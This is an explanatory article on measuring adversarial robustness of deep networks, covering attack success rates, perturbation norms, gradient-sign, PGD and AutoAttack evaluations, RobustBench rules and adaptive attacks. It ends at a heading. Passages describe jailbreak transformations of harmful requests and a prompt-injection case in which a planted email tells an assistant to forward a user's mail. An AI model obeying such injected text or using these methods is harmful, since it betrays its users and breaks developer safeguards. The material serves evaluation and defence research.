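# Minimising adversarial attack success rates: what robustness targets for deep networks should mean

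## What does an adversarial attack success rate count?

An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a machine-learning system fail. An attacker may alter a photograph until an image classifier names the wrong object, or reword a request until a chatbot gives an answer that its developer forbids. Such attacks predate today's neural networks. By 2004, spammers were getting past filters by adding innocent words to their messages. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the search succeeds, and researchers who propose a defence report how far it lowers that rate.

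### How small changes mislead a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input. For an image, the input is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, and the label is a word such as "teapot". A neural network computes the label through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the network labelled images and measures how wrong each answer is. This measure, called the loss, is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly.

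Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. Anyone who has the network can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel so that the loss rises. Repeating these small changes often makes the network mislabel the image.

Two groups published attacks of this kind in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. The detectors counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine,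 which compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold. An attacker who knew the type of detector but not its parameters, and who trained a copy on 100 files, did only slightly worse.

The other group worked on images and gave the phenomenon its name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly. For each photograph x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give a label they had chosen, while keeping x + r a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on the chosen label. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the altered photographs are hard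 to tell from the originals by eye. The group picked the examples at random and did not select among them afterwards.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. The paper's simplest example is a classifier of this form that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits after an attacker moved each pixel by 0.25, though people can still read the altered digits easily.

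It is less clear whether this explanation holds for deep networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same photographs to different resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to build as the number of pixels rose. They do not settle whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks is mainly responsible.

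### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and y for its correct label. An adversarial example is an altered input x' for which

D(x, x') ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ y.

Here D is some measure of the distance between two inputs, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker without this limit could change what the image means. If the attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a network that answers "dog" is correct. The definition therefore assumes that changes within the budget do not alter the true label. Limiting the size of the change is not always appropriate, however, because a malware author can rewrite a program as much as he likes, provided that it still does its damage.

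Not all researchers use this definition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three versions: the network changes its answer, its answer is wrong for the altered input, or its answer differs from the true label of the original input. The three nearly coincide if the network is accurate and the change is small. They differ on inputs that the network got wrong before the change, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers vary in whether they include those inputs.

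An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular label. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. A malware author needs a targeted attack, because only the label "harmless" is useful to him. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks on photographs needed only modestly larger changes than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrowed as resolution rose.

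Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the network's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its outputs, which may include probabilities or just the label. Hiding the parameters protects a network less than it seems to, because an attacker can build adversarial examples on another network and try them on the hidden one. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in two and trained a separate network on each half. They computed changes on one network and enlarged them to an average size of 0.1, which made the other network misclassify 43% of test digits. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%. The attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources together make up the threat model.

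The same search works on language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model give output that its developer forbids. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful request. For instance, the user adds an instruction to begin the answer with words of agreement, or writes the request in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user. For example, if an assistant summarises someone's mail, a message in the inbox could tell it to forward the other messages to a stranger.

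Two parts of the image definition do not apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak need not resemble any innocent text, so there is often no natural ε. There is also no correct label to compare with the output, so a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to decide whether the attack succeeded.

Operators need a low attack success rate when someone can profit from fooling their system. Carlini and colleagues list malware and spam filters, detectors of sexual images, ad blockers and voice assistants. They are less sure about the often-repeated example of a road sign that misleads a self-driving car, because attackers may have little financial motive to harm cars. Car makers still have reason to run such attacks on their own systems, since they can reveal rare failures that could also happen by chance. Agents built on language models are more widely exposed because they read text from strangers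 and then take actions, so a successful prompt injection can make them send a message or make a payment.

### The rate and its denominator

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the usual measures out as formulas. Let N be the number of test images and M the number that the network labels correctly before any attack. For an untargeted attack,

attack success rate = (images that the network gets right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ M

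robust accuracy = (images that the network still gets right after the attack) ÷ N.

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 285 of those 950. This experiment yields several correct percentages.

| Measure | Count | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (nobody has altered the images) | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Attack success among images the network first got right | 285 | 950 | 30% |
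| Attack success among all images | 285 | 1,000 | 28.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 665 | 1,000 | 66.5% |
| Total error under attack | 335 | 1,000 | 33.5% |

The total number of errors exceeds the number of successful attacks because it also counts the 50 images that the network misclassified without an attack. If those 50 stay wrong under attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, which here is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665.

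The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival network gets only 800 of the 1,000 images right and the attack flips 200 of those 800. Its attack success rate is 25%, better than the first network's 30%, but its robust accuracy is 60%, worse than 66.5%. A program that answers "cat" to every image has an attack success rate of zero, because no change to an image alters its answer. It would therefore meet any target based only on attack success rate, even though it would be wrong on 90% of images if there were ten equally common classes.

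Some researchers deliberately divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks whose parameters take only two values, uses this ratio to compare models of unequal clean accuracy. In the example, the ratio favours the rival, 75% to 70%. This is a reasonable way to isolate how much accuracy an attack removes, but a user who wants correct answers will care more about accuracy under attack itself.

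The denominator can change even within one paper. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all N images instead of M, and they count every image that ends up with the attacker's chosen label. An image that the network already gave that label before the attack would therefore count as a success. For language models, the usual rate is the fraction of attacks that the judge accepts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the meaning of this rate varies between and within studies, for example in how repeated attempts at one request are treated.

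### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy is an average over inputs that were not selected to cause errors. It can be very high even when adversarial examples lie close to almost every input. One of the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained misclassified 1.54% of test digits, but adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise is a poor substitute for a search for adversarial examples. When the same researchers added noise of size 1, people could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%.

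They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, although one lies near virtually every test image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the trained classifier to a Potemkin village because it works on naturally occurring inputs but is a façade elsewhere. Whatever the explanation, rare failures are hard to find by sampling. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. But an attacker who finds the bad input by other means can send it on every attempt.

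What matters is therefore a worst case over the allowed inputs. Carlini and colleagues write one version of it as

the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x'), y) over all x' within distance ε of x ],

where L is the loss. The average still runs over ordinary inputs, but for each of them the attacker takes the most damaging change on offer. Robust accuracy in its strict sense follows the same pattern. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction of data points that the classifier labels correctly under every change that the threat model permits.

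### What a failed attack proves

Nobody can compute that figure exactly for networks of useful size. For the common distance measures, the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast enough to use as the problem grows. So researchers run an attack and count the adversarial examples it finds. Anyone can confirm one of these by running the network on it, but when the attack finds none, there may be none or the attack may have missed them.

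A measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, which is the share of inputs for which some allowed change works. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender would have to show that no attack succeeds.

In an early case, the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines under the plain gradient attack. This was because the networks' output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps on most files. The researchers then added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the keyword counts of legitimate ones. This gave the search a direction where the gradient provided almost none, and the same networks turned out to be easier to evade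 than they had looked.

Running several attacks tightens the bound, as long as you count an image as flipped when any of them flips it. Suppose two attacks each flip 200 of the 950 images in the example, with 115 in common. Each attack alone gives a rate of 21%, but together they flip 285 images, or 30%.

The bound also depends on every counted success being real. For images, the perturbation budget must be small enough to preserve the true label. For language models, a lenient judge can count harmless answers as successes and push the measured rate above the true one. The bound applies only to the tested inputs, and extending it to all inputs of that kind introduces sampling error.

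Croce and colleagues maintain the RobustBench leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. It lists each model's robust accuracy under a fixed set of attacks beside the best known value, which falls whenever somebody finds a stronger attack. For the top entry in an early edition, a model from March 2021, the two figures were 66.58% and 66.56%. The small gap is encouraging, but even the lower figure is only an upper bound on that model's true robust accuracy.

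## How is robustness measured under different threat models?

A defence with 50% robust accuracy can be good or useless, depending on what the attacker could do. Before the test begins, the threat model specifies what the attacker is allowed to do, including how many queries and how much computing time the attack may use.

Dong and colleagues divide black-box attacks into three types according to what the attacker knows about the target. In transfer-based attacks, the attacker builds the attack on a substitute network trained on the same data. Score-based attacks use the target's output probabilities, while decision-based attacks use only its predicted label. Attacks that query the target need a limit on the number of queries, which Dong and colleagues set at 20,000 for score-based attacks.

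Most tests on images leave computing time out of the threat model. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, object that an attack that takes days is of little use to someone who has to act in real time. They measure what an attack costs as

size of the change + θ × computing time,

where θ is 0 for an attacker with ample computers and 2 for one who cares twice as much about time as about distortion.

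### Norms and budgets

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single length. Many of the tests below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. If δ is the list of changes to these numbers, the three common measures are:

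- l-infinity: the largest single change in δ, ignoring its sign
- l2: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance
- l0: how many of the numbers have changed at all

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

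With an l2 budget of 0.5, which is also common for CIFAR-10, the attacker can move one colour value by 127 levels and leave the rest alone, or move every value by about 2.3 levels. An l∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by 8 levels, which produces an l2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Neither budget is stricter than the other, since each permits changes that the other forbids. An l0 budget of 10 lets the attacker change up to ten values by any amount.

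The right budget depends on the data. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, researchers often allow 0.3, almost ten times as much as for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues justify large changes to digits by noting that each pixel shows little more than "ink" or "no ink". Image size also matters, because a fixed l2 budget allows less change per value as the number of values grows. Dong and colleagues test ImageNet networks that take images of different sizes, so they divide the l2 distance by the square root of the number of values.

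### From a weighted sum to the gradient-sign attack

A classifier that computes a weighted sum shows how much damage each budget permits. Let its score be

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and let it answer "cat" whenever s is positive. A change δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. As described above, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε does most damage by moving every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The worst possible shift is therefore

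ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.01. Their absolute values add up to 30.72, and multiplying by 8/255 gives a shift of about 0.96. Changing one colour value alone would shift the score by only 0.0003. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the terms would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, which is why random noise of the same size has so little effect.

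Other budgets give different results for the same classifier. Under an l2 budget, the worst change is proportional to the weights and shifts the score by ε times the l2 norm of the weights, or 0.28 for a budget of 0.5. Under an l0 budget, an attacker would have to move at least 96 values across their whole range to shift the score by 0.96. The l2 attacker therefore cannot change the classification of a photograph with a score of 0.5, but the l-infinity attacker can if the pixel values can change enough without leaving their allowed range.

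A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but close to a given image its loss behaves approximately like one, with the gradient g in place of the weights:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The argument for the weighted sum then carries over, and the best change under an l-infinity budget is

x' = x + ε × sign(g).

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation. It finds the most damaging change exactly for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and only approximates it for deeper networks, though it often works. With ε = 0.25, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, and with ε = 0.1 it produced an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10.

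The method's success does not prove that networks are close to linear over the whole distance ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this assumption on networks whose output is exactly linear within each of many small regions. If the linear explanation held, an image and its gradient-sign version would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones. The networks were also less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. An attacker who computes the gradient only once may therefore be following an outdated direction by the time he has moved the full ε.

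### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this procedure, called projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test. Under an l-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point within the budget.
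2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each colour value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε away from its original, put it back at the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values that have left the scale from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α × sign(gradient of L at xₜ) ],

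where Π, the projection, is the correction in step 4. Take a red value of 120, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2 levels. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four rounds from the original image. The fifth round takes it to 130 and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign in the sixth round, the value goes down to 126, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make. Under an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

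PGD can stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, even when a far more damaging change exists elsewhere within the budget. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

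The conjecture assumes that PGD works properly, which is not guaranteed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified several weaknesses in how PGD was used. The step size is fixed, although the result depends heavily on it, and the attack runs the same way whether or not it is making progress. The loss also usually levels off after a few iterations, so an attack run for 1,000 iterations is not necessarily stronger than one run for 50.

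The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, can also fail. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% still scored 79.67% under a gradient attack with this loss. Dividing the network's raw class scores by the same constant before converting them into probabilities left its predictions unchanged, but restored usable gradients and revealed a much lower robust accuracy. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples.

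### AutoAttack

Researchers who propose a defence normally run the attacks on it themselves, and they choose the step size, the loss and the number of restarts. A poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could choose these settings badly, so they built AutoAttack, a test that combines four attacks and has no settings to choose.

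Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and check their progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far. One version uses the usual loss. The other uses a loss that depends only on the ratio of gaps between the network's raw scores:

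− (score of the correct class − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

If a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and the next two classes 7 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 7) ÷ (10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so extreme confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish. AutoAttack runs a targeted variant of this loss against the nine most likely wrong classes.

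The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than maximising the loss within a budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with identical settings on 49 published deterministic networks. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the exception, the AutoAttack result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from 180 restarts of a PGD variant. AutoAttack also gave lower figures for all nine results on randomized networks.

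Much of this success comes from the diversity of the attacks. One network kept 89.48% accuracy against the PGD version with the usual loss and 0% against the other version. FAB and Square Attack failed almost as badly on other networks, leaving accuracy up to 59 and 70 points, respectively, above the lowest measured. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four, although it uses the least information about the network. Combining attacks also helps when none of them fails. For one CIFAR-10 network, the two best attacks left accuracies of 29.73% and 29.10%, and the ensemble left 26.93%.

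Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. They chose its component attacks by hand, whereas *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that automatically assembles an ensemble from the same kinds of attack. Sheatsley and colleagues note that a fixed ensemble can miss weaknesses that an expert would find by studying the particular defence.

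### Which networks RobustBench accepts

A leaderboard with a standard attack invites defences that merely disable that attack. Croce and colleagues therefore restricted the kinds of network that they accept on RobustBench. As they described the rules in their paper on the benchmark:

- The network's gradients with respect to the input must in general not be zero. A network that first rounds its inputs coarsely, for instance, gives a gradient attack nothing to follow.
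- The network must give the same output every time it sees the same input. Randomness disturbs attacks that estimate a direction from outputs, and it makes even robust accuracy harder to define.
- The network must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a process is very expensive or impossible.

Submitters must also have a public paper and share the trained parameters with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without the parameters can be listed temporarily as "unverified".

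The restrictions exclude some defences that might be sound. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias but prefer it to listing figures they cannot trust, since each defence outside the rules needs its own attack. The leaderboard also omits ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* adds them so that readers can see how much clean accuracy each robust network loses.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when a network is within the rules. One defence had a self-reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack, which only queries the network yet was more effective than the other three attacks, which have full access to it. This is suspicious, because an attacker who can see the parameters can also do everything that a query-only attacker can. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to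 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

### One budget, the smallest change, or a curve

RobustBench fixes a budget and reports the accuracy that remains. One can instead find the smallest change that makes the network err on each image, and report the median. These two measures can rank defences in opposite orders. Dong and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 networks both ways. Among them, RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions, and Convex is trained with a method that yields mathematical guarantees for very small changes. They attacked the networks with BIM, a version of PGD without random starts.

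| Defence | Clean accuracy | Median smallest change (l-infinity) | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |

RSE has the better median, and Convex has the better accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Both results are consistent with RSE's accuracy starting much higher but falling faster as the budget grows, so that Convex overtakes it somewhere between 0.016 and 0.031.

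A robustness curve plots accuracy against the size of the perturbation budget, from zero to a value at which the network fails completely. An attack that finds the smallest successful change to each image gives the whole curve in one run, because the tester only has to count how many of these changes fall within each budget. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester has to search for the smallest budget that works on each image.

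Dong and colleagues also found that the accuracy curves of good defences can cross. TRADES and PGD-AT are both forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacks recomputed during training. TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and PGD-AT at 0.15. Since 0.15 amounts to 38 levels per colour value, someone who cares only about barely visible changes can ignore that crossing. The threat model should determine the budget, and a curve lets readers with different threat models use the same experiment.

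A second curve plots accuracy against the number of rounds or queries. If one network's accuracy falls to zero after 10 rounds and another's after 100, their worst-case accuracy is the same, but the second takes more effort to attack. This matters if attackers have to pay for queries or if the operator blocks users who send too many. It matters less for a white-box attacker, who can run 100 rounds on their own computer.

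Reducing a curve to one number brings back some of the old problems. Sheatsley and colleagues first compared attacks on MNIST by the budget each needed to push accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB, two attacks that look for the smallest adversarial changes, reduced accuracy steeply with almost no budget but never got it below 1%, so they were counted as failures. The area under the curve avoids this problem, but it depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare networks whose clean accuracies differ.

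### When the attack software is at fault

All of these measures rely on the attack working as described. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a project that tests attacks instead of defences. It ran 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Attacks often use different amounts of computing because some restart several times or tune their own settings. AttackBench therefore gives each attack the same allowance of passes through the network, counting both forward passes, which compute an output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

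For each network, the project combines the best result of any attack at each budget into one curve. An attack's optimality is a score from 0 to 1 that rises as its own curve gets closer to this best one. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, although both programs had the same name. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed in some conditions or mishandled the numbering of the labels.

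These percentages show that a defender who picks the wrong library can report a much higher robust accuracy than the network really has, even if the chosen attack is not weak on paper. They do not show how many images each program flipped. The best curve is only the best among the attacks that AttackBench tried, so an attack can score near 100% and still miss adversarial examples. Testers can reduce the risk of overestimating robustness by first running their software on a network with a reliable published result.

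### One network under several threat models

The table uses figures from Dong and colleagues to compare attackers with different levels of knowledge at the same budget of 8/255. It gives accuracy over all test images for an undefended network, PGD-AT and RSE. NES and NATTACK are both score-based attacks. NES uses the target's outputs to estimate a gradient, and NATTACK uses them to learn which kinds of random change tend to succeed.

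| Attack | What the attacker uses | No defence | PGD-AT | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.6% | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| BIM | Parameters and gradients | 0.0% | 48.3% | 23.5% |
| BIM, transferred | A substitute network | 70.3% | 70.2% | 60.0% |
| NES | Output probabilities | 0.0% | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| NATTACK | Output probabilities | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6% |

The transferred attack alone understates the benefit of PGD-AT, because the undefended network does just as well against it for a reason that has little to do with robustness. Dong and colleagues built the transferred examples on TRADES, an adversarially trained network, and Croce and colleagues later found that examples built on robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones. The undefended network could have done much worse if the substitute had been an ordinary network. Anyone reporting a transfer result therefore has to name the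 substitute.

The two score-based attacks have the same access to the network, so the differences between their rows come entirely from the choice of attack. RSE scores 79.7% against NES, probably because its random outputs spoil the estimated gradient, but 48.6% against NATTACK. Against PGD-AT, NATTACK is almost exactly as damaging as the white-box attack, so hiding that network's parameters would give very little protection from an attacker with 20,000 queries per image. Mądry and colleagues found a wider gap between white-box and black-box attacks on their own CIFAR-10 network, which had 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transferred ones.

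Changing the perturbation budget can matter just as much. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-10, a CIFAR-10 network with 91% clean accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 47.97% at a budget of 4/255 and to 9.92% at 8/255. If a report gave only the first figure, JEM-10 would seem about as robust as PGD-AT, which has a similar accuracy under BIM at 8/255.

#### Several kinds of change at once

An attacker who can alter every colour value slightly can usually also alter a few of them a lot. A network facing such an attacker has to withstand the union of the two sets of changes, and its accuracy on the union can be far lower than on either set. Suppose a network keeps 60% accuracy against one kind of change and 55% against the other. Its accuracy on the union is 55% if every image misclassified under the first kind is also misclassified under the second, but only 15% if the failures overlap as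 little as possible.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the trade-offs of making a network resist several kinds of change together. One of their CIFAR-10 tests combined an l-infinity budget of 4/255 with an l1 budget of 2,000/255, where l1 is the sum of the absolute changes. These budgets allow very different attacks. With 2,000 brightness levels to distribute, the l1 attacker could change seven colour values from 0 to 255 and have some levels left. The l-infinity budget allows all 3,072 values to move by 4 levels, which would take 12,288 levels under l1. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks for these networks, so the accuracies might be lower with random restarts.

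Nobody can list every kind of change in advance, so it matters whether robustness extends to attacks that training did not include. The evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training against l-infinity changes also helped against l2 changes. DeepDefense, a method intended for l2 changes, had 0% accuracy under BIM at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, but it may have been weak even against l2 changes, so this result is little evidence of how well real l2 robustness carries over. Croce and colleagues observed that networks trained for robustness, especially against l2 changes, tended to do better on images with ordinary defects such as noise or blur. Nobody chooses those defects to cause errors, so the improvement is in average accuracy, not worst-case accuracy.

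#### Choosing among 576 attacks

Sheatsley and colleagues asked whether any single attack is best under all conditions. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts: four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient (including none), three norms, four methods for taking steps, and two optional extras, such as a random start. Combining these parts in every possible way gave 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They ran the attacks on seven datasets, including images, phishing websites, network intrusions and malware, and repeated the comparison with different weights on computing time.

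No attack was best in every setting. Rankings under one norm did not carry over to another, particularly between l0 and l-infinity. Attacks that did well on MNIST did almost equally well on pictures of clothing in the same format, but rankings on CIFAR-10 did not match those on any other dataset. Adversarial training also changed the rankings: under an l2 budget on MNIST, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 on the adversarially trained one. A tester who chooses an attack based on its performance on an undefended network could therefore end up with one of the weakest attacks against a defended one.

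This experiment covers only white-box, untargeted attacks, and "best" means best among the 576. It still gives a strong reason to prefer a varied ensemble, and to choose its members by testing them on networks similar to the one being evaluated.

### Do real attackers stay within a small budget?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that few real attackers are confined to a small norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Someone uploading a forbidden picture, for example, can crop it, rotate it or add a border. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many colour values by far more than 8 levels, but anyone can still see what it shows.

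Outside image recognition, the norm ball can be too permissive as well as too narrow. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that an altered program must still run and an altered network packet must still follow its protocol. A small numerical change may violate either requirement. Even for images, critics doubt that the norms match what people perceive.

Defenders of the norm ball mostly accept these points and make a more modest claim for it. Mądry and colleagues want a precise statement of which attacks a network should resist, so that a claim of robustness is definite enough for others to try to refute. They treat the l-infinity ball as a step towards better measures of similarity. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a high rank on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in deployment.

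Robustness within the 8/255 ball is necessary for robustness to an attacker who can make larger changes only if he can also set each colour value exactly. Someone who uploads image files can do this, so every change in the ball is available to him, and a network that fails inside the ball also fails against him. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot control individual pixels, because the camera, light and distance determine how the sticker changes them. Accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at best indirect evidence of robustness to stickers, and the tester needs a threat model that describes them.

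## Why do defences that stop known attacks fail against adaptive ones?

A test with one fixed attack measures how often that attack works. The threat model usually allows many other attacks, and the defence has to withstand all of them. To write this in symbols, let S(a, x) be 1 if attack a makes the defended network fail on input x, and 0 if it does not. Let a₀ be a static attack, which the tester chose before the defence existed or without regard to it. A test with a₀ estimates

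the average over x of S(a₀, x),

while the true attack success rate is

the average over x of [ the maximum of S(a, x) over all allowed attacks a ].

Because a₀ is one of the allowed attacks, the static rate is only a lower bound on the true rate. The formulas allow a defence to stop a₀ on every image and still fail on every image against another attack.

The order in which the two sides choose makes a large difference likely. Suppose there are two possible defences and two possible attacks, with these attack success rates:

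| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Defence 2 | 90% | 5% |

If researchers know only attack A, they pick defence 1 and report a rate of 5%. An attacker who studies defence 1 switches to attack B and succeeds 90% of the time. Choosing defence 2 would not have helped, because the attacker would then have used attack A. If R(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defence d, the general rule is

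max over a of [ min over d of R(d, a) ] ≤ min over d of [ max over a of R(d, a) ].

The defender chooses after seeing the attack in the left-hand side, and the attacker chooses after seeing the defence in the right-hand side. Their values in the example are 5% and 90%, respectively. A static test is close to the left-hand side because researchers can keep adjusting a defence until the known attack fails. The right-hand side applies to a deployed defence, which stays fixed while attackers study it.

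For this reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask researchers to end their evaluation with an adaptive attack, designed after every detail of the defence is final. They compare this attack to test data in machine learning. If researchers change the defence in response, they need a new attack on the new version.

### Gradient masking

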